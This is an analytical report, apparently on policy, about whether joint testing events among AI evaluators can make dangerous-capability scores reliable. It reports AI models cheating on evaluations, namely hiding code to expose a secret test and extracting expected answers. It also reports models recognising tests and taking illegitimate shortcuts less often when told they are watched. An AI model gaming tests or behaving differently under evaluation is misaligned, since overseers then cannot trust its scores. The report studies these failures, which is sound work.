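Scores depend on how evaluators count runs that aren't clear successes or failures, such as refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 40 hacking tasks and solves 20 of the other 30. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures and 67% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 50% describes what an ordinary user would get. The 67% is closer to what a criminal could get after bypassing the safeguards, although the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many runs refusals affected.

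Cheating can change a result even more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the contents of a secret test. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then estimated the model's time horizon in three ways.

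| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

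OpenAI's playbook describes METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, which first produced an estimate of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating. An organisation that skipped this review would have published a figure about twice as high from the same data. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as cheating, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Different prompts can therefore affect a score both by changing what the model does and by changing how many runs reviewers disqualify.

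### Errors, choices and noise

A lab could object that many of these differences are intentional, since testing a model's best performance needs a different setup from a controlled comparison of two models. Requiring one setup would make the scores match but also hide capabilities that a determined attacker could draw out.

This is a good argument against a universal harness, but it doesn't justify leaving differences unexplained. Many of the differences above were unintentional, such as the omission of the marker that prompts Kimi K2 to begin its reply.

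Investigators can sort most differences into noise, errors and deliberate choices with two checks. They should first repeat the runs, because a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs is probably noise. If the gap persists, they should show each team what its code did. Anything the team didn't intend is an error, but if the team defends its setup, investigators still need to decide whether that choice suits the claim.

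| Difference | Kind | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A host leaves out a marker that the model needs | Error | Fix the code and run the test again |
| One answer or all correct answers in the virology test | Choice | State the version next to the score |
| 2 million or 50 million tokens | Choice | Use equal budgets to compare models; to find a model's limit, raise the budget until the score stops rising |
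| Cheating counts as failure or success | Choice where the instructions are silent | Agree on a rule and publish the result under each alternative |
| A gap of two tasks out of 40 | Probably noise | Run more attempts |

A limit of 2 million tokens is acceptable for a quick comparison of two models. But if a lab uses the same result to claim that a model cannot carry out an attack, the claim is wrong whenever the model would have succeeded with a larger budget. A low score alone doesn't show whether it would have. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, on AISI's methods, points out that a pass rate also doesn't indicate whether more engineering would have let the model solve more tasks.

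Premise 4 therefore holds in the respect that matters most, since named evaluations leave gaps that independent teams fill differently. The causes resemble those that Castori and colleagues found in network software: coding errors, unclear text and incompatible choices. The evidence is stronger on how differences arise than on how often they affect safety claims, because most of it comes from general benchmarks, open models or deliberate experiments.

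The analogy is weaker for tests of a model's best performance. Two network programs should behave alike, so any disagreement is a problem to fix. If four teams get a model to solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks and a fifth gets 60% without cheating, the fifth team's result is the best evidence of what the model can do. A proficiency test might flag that team as an outlier, even though the other four need to improve their elicitation.

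## Joint tests that AI evaluators have already run

The most direct way to explain why two organisations got different results is to have both test the same model, then compare their code and logs. Government AI institutes did this in late 2024 and have since published results from two larger joint exercises. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models.

The institutes belong to a network that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they also refocused its work on the science of evaluation.

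Each of these exercises can be judged as a bake-off, though none set out to copy one. A full event would need the same evaluation on the same model, separate runs, shared logs, a chance to correct errors, and published results.

### The 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise, which the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks unrelated to danger. The institutes knew that two of these were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they wanted to learn how to test together. Their technical staff met weekly, recorded their settings and used two testing frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot.

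One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score is the percentage of final answers that exactly match the correct number. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. Its error rate in Singapore's run was almost three times its error rate in the US run.

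The three teams shared and debugged their code, exchanged output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and output parsing, the step that extracts the final answer from the model's text. A low token limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer, and a parser can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Either fault can lower the score on problems the model is able to solve. Singapore's result then rose to 96.2%.

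The margins of error determine whether the remaining differences matter. The report gives scores of 94.8 ± 0.6 for the UK and 96.4 ± 0.5 for the US, but it doesn't define the plus-or-minus figures or give one for Singapore. If the institutes used the standard GSM8K test set of 1,319 questions, the figures match one standard error. For the UK, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1319) is about 0.6 percentage points, and the same formula gives 0.5 for the US.

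If the figures are standard errors, the 1.6-point gap between the UK and US results is about twice its standard error of 0.8, so chance could just about explain it. If they were 95% confidence intervals instead, the gap would be about four times its standard error and almost certainly real. Both institutes presumably used the same questions, so these calculations probably overstate the role of chance.

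The worked examples may explain part of the gap, since the US and Singapore, which shared theirs, ended only 0.2 points apart. The network called the updated results aligned and reported no further investigation.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, pairs passages of text with questions, some of which the passages don't answer. The institutes used it to see how often the model made up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. This time the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts.

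| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, after extra work on the prompt | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The 9.4-point gap between the UK and the US is far too large to be chance, but there was no error to correct. The comparison does not show which choice helped most, because the US changed both the reasoning and the instructions. The network suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompts to give a fuller picture of what the model can do.

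The first US and Singapore scores differed by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 5.2 points on SQuAD2.0. The GSM8K gap came from faults in the set-up, and the SQuAD2.0 gap from deliberate choices. The institutes could tell this from their written settings and shared logs, but not from the size of the gaps alone.

The third benchmark, MMMLU, tests knowledge in 14 languages. Only the US ran it, so there was nothing to compare.

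The GSM8K result supports premises 2 and 3. A score of 89.9% looks plausible, and comparing results with two other teams exposed Singapore's error. The pilot had every element of an event, and it named the institute behind each score, which confidential events such as the Plugtests don't do. However, the stakes were low, because the institutes don't sell models and a poor score in school mathematics would not have delayed a release.

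### Ten languages and one main testing team

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The network published a summary in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes translated prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and the nine other languages.

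A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Singapore also sent the responses to the other institutes with a guide, and their staff judged them. This compared a judge model with people on the same runs, but it did little to compare the institutes with one another, because each one labelled responses in different languages.

The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). It isn't always clear what these rates measure. The report's main figure for French is 8.3%, but the French institute's chapter reports 3% disagreement on whether a response was acceptable and 8% on whether it was a refusal.

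Even a low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for one model's responses to 400 prompts.

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 319 | 40 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 41 |

The judge agreed with the human reviewers on 90% of the responses but missed 40 of the 81 that they found unacceptable. A lab using only this judge would report that about 10% of responses were unacceptable, while the reviewers found about 20% unacceptable. For the other model, the judge missed 19 of the 30 responses that the reviewers found unacceptable.

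The judge often passed responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. It also made obvious mistakes. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

The human labels were also imperfect. Annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each response, which may have influenced them. Japan's institute recommended hiding both in future. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reread a response.

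Translation and national law also changed some of the tests. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent-sounding word that means "copy". Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything illegal, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. A shared set of prompts is therefore not quite a common specification once each country translates it and applies its own law.

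Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs with the same settings on slightly different serving set-ups to see whether the set-up affected the results. An interoperability testing event needs this kind of check. Vij and colleagues do not include the outcome of these repeat runs among their methodological findings.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes agreed on prompts in advance, which the network says made the review faster than in the pilot. Only the UK ran the tests, which were Cybench and a French benchmark on Mistral Large, so nobody could find an error by comparing two teams' work, as the institutes had done with Singapore's GSM8K result.

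### Agents, shared code and pooled results

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the US took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the network's largest so far. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), came out the following January.

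Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The institutes again compared human labels with those of judge models, but this time they kept the judges' labels off the main annotation sheet. The two judges' labels differed from the human labels on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were more lenient in most languages. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, but the models, tasks and languages had also changed, so the new annotation sheet may not be the reason.

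The report's own figures are slightly inconsistent. One model's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's chapter but 60% in France's. According to the main text, one judge disagreed with people on at most 36% of tasks in any language, but the Mandarin chapter reports 34% for fraud and 52% for leaks, which average well above 36%. Annotators marked some runs as impossible to assess, and the institutes may have counted those runs differently. If so, they calculated different percentages from the same data even though Singapore had given them automated calculators to keep the figures consistent.

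The UK led the cybersecurity strand, which comes closest to the tests that support labs' safety claims. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks, Cybench and the 79 hacking tasks in InterCode. The testers started from a shared baseline, then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Shared baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 |
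| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers estimated from the data |
| Prompt | Standard | Two versions that encouraged step-by-step reasoning |
| Tools | Bash and Python | Bash or Python tool removed |

Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference in a statistical analysis of all the runs, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In the runs used to compare prompts, Model E with the standard prompt solved about 68% of InterCode tasks but only about 11% of Cybench tasks.

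Temperature was the exception, though the report is inconsistent about which model it affected. The analysis says that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but the list of key findings says the reverse, and UK AISI's summary repeats that claim. The analysis is probably right, because it gives detailed figures, such as a drop of about 39% in Model E's average InterCode score between the lowest and highest temperatures.

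These results don't show that settings rarely matter. Only two models took part, and the confidence intervals were wide, so the exercise could have missed moderate effects. Some of the changes were also mild. For example, the testers removed the Python tool but left Python on the machine, so the models ran it through Bash. Their success rates changed little, but Model F's token use on InterCode rose about 120-fold.

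The token result may also reflect how weak the models were. On Cybench, Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures, but it often spent its tokens repeating the same plan. In later tests, AISI found that newer models gain much more from a larger token budget. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide what a more capable model can do.

This strand shows very little about how the institutes compare. All three used the same baseline settings and the same Cybench code, which the US institute wrote. They divided up the variations and the analysis. The report breaks the results down by model and benchmark but doesn't compare the institutes' baselines with one another. The institutes learned how certain settings affect a score, but readers can't tell whether all three would have reported the same score for the same model.

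Reading the transcripts revealed faults that such a comparison would probably have missed, because a fault in the shared task files would lower every institute's score and the scores could still agree. One InterCode prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of similar problems, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's.

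*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three, and the records don't show whether this was by choice. An institute that only writes tasks or labels responses contributes useful expertise but doesn't find out whether its own test set-up works. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the network.

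### When two rivals tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so their 2025 exchange bears on premise 5, whether rivals will take part. In early summer, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published their findings simultaneously that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to keep them from blocking the tests.

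OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at keeping a secret password but generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes its exchange with OpenAI as "simultaneous alignment assessments". Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. The other three OpenAI models were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic cautioned that the science of such evaluations was "new and far from mature".

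OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. Participants in a joint event would run the same test on the same model, but here neither company could check the other's results. If OpenAI's scorer had mistaken some of Claude's refusals for harmful answers, Anthropic's results could not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic asked different questions and scored them differently. To check OpenAI's result, Anthropic would have had to run OpenAI's test on Claude as well.

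OpenAI's post shows that this risk was real. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic scorer. Another test replayed conversations that human testers had devised to trick particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on it, but that may partly be because the testers had not searched for Claude's weak points. OpenAI left out some tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently. The company wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

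The exchange was also useful because an outsider can look for problems that a developer may never think to test for. Anthropic's tests, for example, covered unusual subjects such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. OpenAI said, however, that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exchange confirmed known problems more than it uncovered new ones.

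It also offers some support for premise 5, since two rivals allowed each other to publish unflattering results. But their risk was limited because all the models were already on the market, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out. A bad result for an unreleased model could do a company far more harm.

| | Pilot (2024) | Languages (2025) | Agents, cyber strand (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic (2025) |
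|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test on the same model | Yes | Yes, in translation | Yes, with shared code | No |
| Separate runs compared | Yes | Two languages rerun | No comparison in the report | No |
| Logs shared | Code and output logs | Responses, for labelling | Transcripts, for analysis | Excerpts published |
| Errors handled | Singapore's score corrected | Human labels overrode the judge | Bugs reported | Scorer errors noted |
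| Results published | By institute | By language and model | By model | By each company |

Only the pilot had every element of an interoperability testing event, and it tested school mathematics and reading. Nobody in these four exercises compared separate implementations of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### What the best-practice document covers

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreeing on methods should make evaluations more comparable.

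The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders, but that prompts and other settings may differ if the aim is to find out the best a model can do. This is its most useful rule for comparing results. Under this rule, the institutes in the pilot were right to remove the differences in parsing on GSM8K, and they could keep their different prompts on SQuAD2.0.

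The document also recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's work and of any judge model's decisions. They should note the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code version, the prompts and the settings. With these records, a second team could look for a parsing error months later without weekly meetings.

Another recommendation is to start with a small run, check that the results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's own, and investigate any substantial discrepancy. This could catch a badly configured model, but the published score may itself be wrong. An evaluator may also stop looking for errors once the numbers match, and an unreleased model may have no published score.

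The document's advice is voluntary. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also excludes agentic evaluations, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Because hacking evaluations such as Cybench and ExploitBench are agentic, the document only partly covers claims about dangerous capabilities. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether a score supports a safety claim.

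The members have not settled how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold details such as sensitive cybersecurity datasets and jailbreak methods. Withholding these would complicate a joint event on dangerous capabilities, because the logs needed to explain a difference in results may also contain a working attack. The network plans to write further guidance, particularly on agents.

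## What agreement between labs does and does not show

Suppose three institutes ran a hacking evaluation on the same model with separate code, corrected their errors as they did for school mathematics in 2024, and all reported 60%. A reader could be fairly sure that the score didn't depend on whose code produced it. But matching scores are less useful than they seem for deciding whether the model is safe to release.

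### Two wrong scores can coexist

When the first TCP programs calculated the checksum differently, they couldn't exchange packets, so the problem was obvious. But an AI evaluation with a faulty parser still produces a percentage, and the lab can publish it beside a competitor's without either company noticing anything wrong.

The contrast with networks is real but easy to overstate. Two phones with the same fault can still call each other, so interoperability tests can miss shared faults too. Evaluators can also get a warning that something is wrong, when another team gets different results on the same model.

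Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They could compare their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, for 14 of the benchmarks and three of the models. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results, where 1 means the same order, was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four. The correlation on those four was probably lower because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai's team didn't, so some answers came back in a form that the scorer couldn't match. Three models are too few for a precise correlation, but the team set the four benchmarks aside because of the comparison.

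Two labs can report the same total, though, and still disagree about individual tasks. Suppose each reports 20 successes on 40 tasks, but lab A passes tasks 1 to 20 and lab B passes tasks 11 to 30. They disagree about 20 tasks. Chance alone could produce this if the model had a 50% probability of solving each task. Running both labs' scorers on the same transcripts, as Im did with the customer service tasks, would show whether the scoring caused the disagreement.

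A lab can get a wrong score without any sign that it is wrong, which is a good reason to hold testing events. Having labs test the same model and share transcripts reveals these errors, provided that the labs' mistakes differ.

### When every lab makes the same mistake

Suppose five labs each use a scorer that has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a particular failed run. If the scorers' errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000. If all five labs use the same judge model, and it always gives the same verdict on the same run, the chance is still 10%, so checking with four more labs does not reduce the risk of a wrong pass.

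Using different judge models should help, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a link between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

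Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) looked at graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong on 48% of these questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would do better, but in an exploratory check, Claude models made some of the same confident errors.

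Those experiments examined models' answers to test questions, while *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, five judge models agreed with one another about as much as human raters agreed among themselves, but the models' agreement with the humans was only 58% and 66% of the human level. On a criterion with checkable requirements, it was 88% of the human level.

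*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on legal reasoning, in which three judge models agreed with one another much more than three people did when rating how comprehensive answers were. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average. But the people barely agreed on this criterion, so their average may not have been a good standard.

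A poor test can mislead everyone even if the scoring is perfect. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Two labs could reproduce each other's BBQ scores exactly and both mistake better reasoning for less bias.

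Comparing independent implementations reveals mistakes that differ between teams. To find mistakes that every team shares, an organiser needs test items with known answers. For example, the organiser could include 20 recorded runs in which experts had confirmed that the model cheated. If every lab judged the same 15 runs to be free of cheating, the organiser would know that the labs shared a fault.

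This works best where experts can verify the answer, as with a captured flag. It doesn't work for a model's best performance, which nobody knows in advance, and it can't make a reasoning test measure bias. An event can reduce the risk of shared error, but agreement alone doesn't rule it out, as NIST's second DNA study showed.

### One framework or several

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends common frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce errors in custom code and make results easier to repeat. OpenAI similarly asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in its Codex harness. This is good advice for a single evaluator, but if everyone follows it, a bug in the common framework affects all the scores, and comparing them won't reveal it. A comparison would not have revealed the misnamed InterCode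 file in the institutes' 2025 cyber exercise either.

If teams wrote everything separately, each would have to build its own logging and error handling and might spend the event fixing elementary bugs, which annoyed participants at the early SIP meetings. A sensible compromise is to share the code that launches and records runs, and to have at least two teams write their own harness and scorer, since those parts are most likely to change the result. The task files also need an independent check.

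### Passing in the laboratory, failing on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how little agreement between labs can mean when a product behaves differently during a test. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected these tests using information such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

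Researchers at West Virginia University had already tested two of the models, a Jetta and a Passat, for a report published in 2014. Both cars met the standard on rollers at a California state laboratory. On the road, portable equipment measured the Jetta's emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's at 5 to 20 times. Any competent laboratory could have reproduced the roller results, so a comparison between laboratories would have shown excellent agreement without revealing the excess emissions, which the researchers found by changing the test conditions.

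Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests. An AI model might come to do the same without anyone intending it, if it learns during training to recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

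Because Li's team asked the models directly, these scores measure what the models can recognise when prompted, which may be more than they would notice unprompted. The ratings also depended on a test setting, namely which model wrote the ordinary transcripts. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, enough to change the models' ranking.

Evaluators who searched an event's transcripts for remarks about being tested would miss a lot of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal inside each of six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses showed it.

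### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising a test does not distort the result if the model behaves normally anyway. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. OpenAI reports that the safety lab Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail by letting it know that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of its abilities. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models change their behaviour little when they say they are being tested.

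Results from November 2026 are less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, then repeated it with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of the original runs but only 7% of the runs with the extra line. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%, respectively. The results come from one task tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative.

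When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during behavioural audits, it found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Readers need this information because an influence that makes a model look safer is much more worrying than one that makes it look worse.

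Some evaluators have withheld results or declined to assess a model because it often said it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment.

This is the strongest objection to the events. Labs that run the same test will get the same misleading result if the model can recognise it as a test, as the emissions laboratories did with cars. An event could follow the West Virginia researchers and vary the conditions, for example by running each task with and without obvious signs of a test. A difference in results would be important evidence that those signs affect the model's behaviour, but matching results would rule out an effect only from the signs the labs tried.

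A lab with access to a model's internals can go further. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with users. Outside evaluators usually can't do this with a closed model.

### Standardising too early

Events might also push everyone towards one method before anybody knows which is right, and the field does look immature. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Some of these concepts may have several separate parts, in which case the benchmarks could all be sound. Either way, making one benchmark the official test would settle by convention a question researchers haven't answered. The institutes also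 haven't settled basic matters such as how flexible report templates should be and how to test complete AI systems as opposed to models, both of which UK AISI lists among their open questions.

TCP's example suggests that an event doesn't have to wait for a mature method. Postel's teams met while the specification was still changing, and their findings helped to change it. An AI event could likewise publish the range of scores from all the reasonable setups, say 40% to 60%, with the settings behind each score. A reader worried about determined attackers would look at the 60%. If the range narrowed to 58% to 60%, the choice of setup would hardly matter.

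Tuning is harder to prevent. Makers of health record software told D'Amore's team that they had concentrated on passing the official validator, and AI developers would have the same incentive to concentrate on passing the shared tasks. Even without deliberate tuning, public tasks can end up in training data. Organisers can replace old tasks with new ones.

Suppose an event replaces half its tasks, and most models solve about 70% of the old tasks and 65% of the new ones. One developer's model solves 90% of the old tasks and 60% of the new. The new tasks seem to be about 5 points harder, so about 25 points of that model's 30-point drop need another explanation. Its developer may have tuned it to the old tasks, or its training data may have included them. But the model could also be better at the kinds of task that the organisers retired, so the gap does not prove either explanation.

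Replacing tasks also makes results harder to compare from year to year, so organisers would need to keep some tasks. On balance, the objection is a good reason not to have one official harness or one official score. It is a much weaker objection to an event that publishes a range of scores and keeps changing its tasks, because a lab gains little by adapting to last year's event.

### From a score to a safety claim

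Even if none of these problems arises, two labs can reach opposite conclusions from the same score. For example, labs A and B might do so when they have different models that each solve 60% of the same hacking tasks, and an event has confirmed both scores.

Two labs may apply different thresholds to the same score. If lab A's policy requires extra precautions at 50% and lab B's at 75%, and both labs' models score 60%, lab A has to treat its model as dangerous while lab B can say that its model lacks the dangerous capability. Real policies often describe thresholds in words, which leaves even more room for judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the next biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what score would have.

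The labs may also have different safeguards. Suppose lab A's filter lets through 1% of harmful requests, lab B's lets through 20%, and each model solves the task 60% of the time once a request gets through. The chance of success per attempt is then 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% at lab A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% at lab B. If attempts are independent and nobody stops the attacker, the chance of at least one success rises with each attempt.

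| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.6% | 6% | 99.8% |
| Lab B | 12% | 72% | Almost 100% |

Whether lab A's safeguards are adequate therefore depends on its threat model, meaning its assumptions about who will attack and how. The AI model scores 60% in every cell of the table, even though the safeguards' adequacy varies with the attacker. They look fairly good against an amateur who gives up after ten attempts, but they are nearly useless against a well-funded group that makes a thousand, unless lab A notices the attack and closes the group's accounts.

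Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model with two levels of safeguards, are a real example. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A hacking test of the underlying model gives one score for both, but the case for releasing each depends on its own safeguards and users.

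Some parts of a safety claim don't depend on scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, which evaluations can help to test. Another is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which no score can establish. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations rather than a worse benchmark score.

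An event can still narrow the dispute. Once labs A and B both accept the 60% figure, neither can blame the other's test, and each has to defend its threshold, its filter and its assumptions about attackers. Other people can then examine those choices, but running the evaluation again won't settle disagreements about them.

| Question | What an event could do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do two labs' scorers mark the same runs alike? | Establish it | Both must mark the same transcripts |
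| Which setting causes a gap between two scores? | Establish it | The labs must change one setting at a time and repeat the runs |
| Do all the labs share a scoring error? | Establish it for the errors tested | Experts must know the right answers beforehand |
| Is a score close to the model's best performance? | Suggest it | Another team may get more out of the model |
| Did a developer tune its model to the event? | Suggest it | New tasks may differ from old ones in other ways |
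| Does the model behave the same outside tests? | Suggest it | Labs can vary only the signs of a test that they think of |
| Does the evaluation measure the danger that matters? | Not reach it | This takes other kinds of test and evidence from real use |
| Are the threshold and threat model right? | Not reach it | These are judgements about harm and about attackers |
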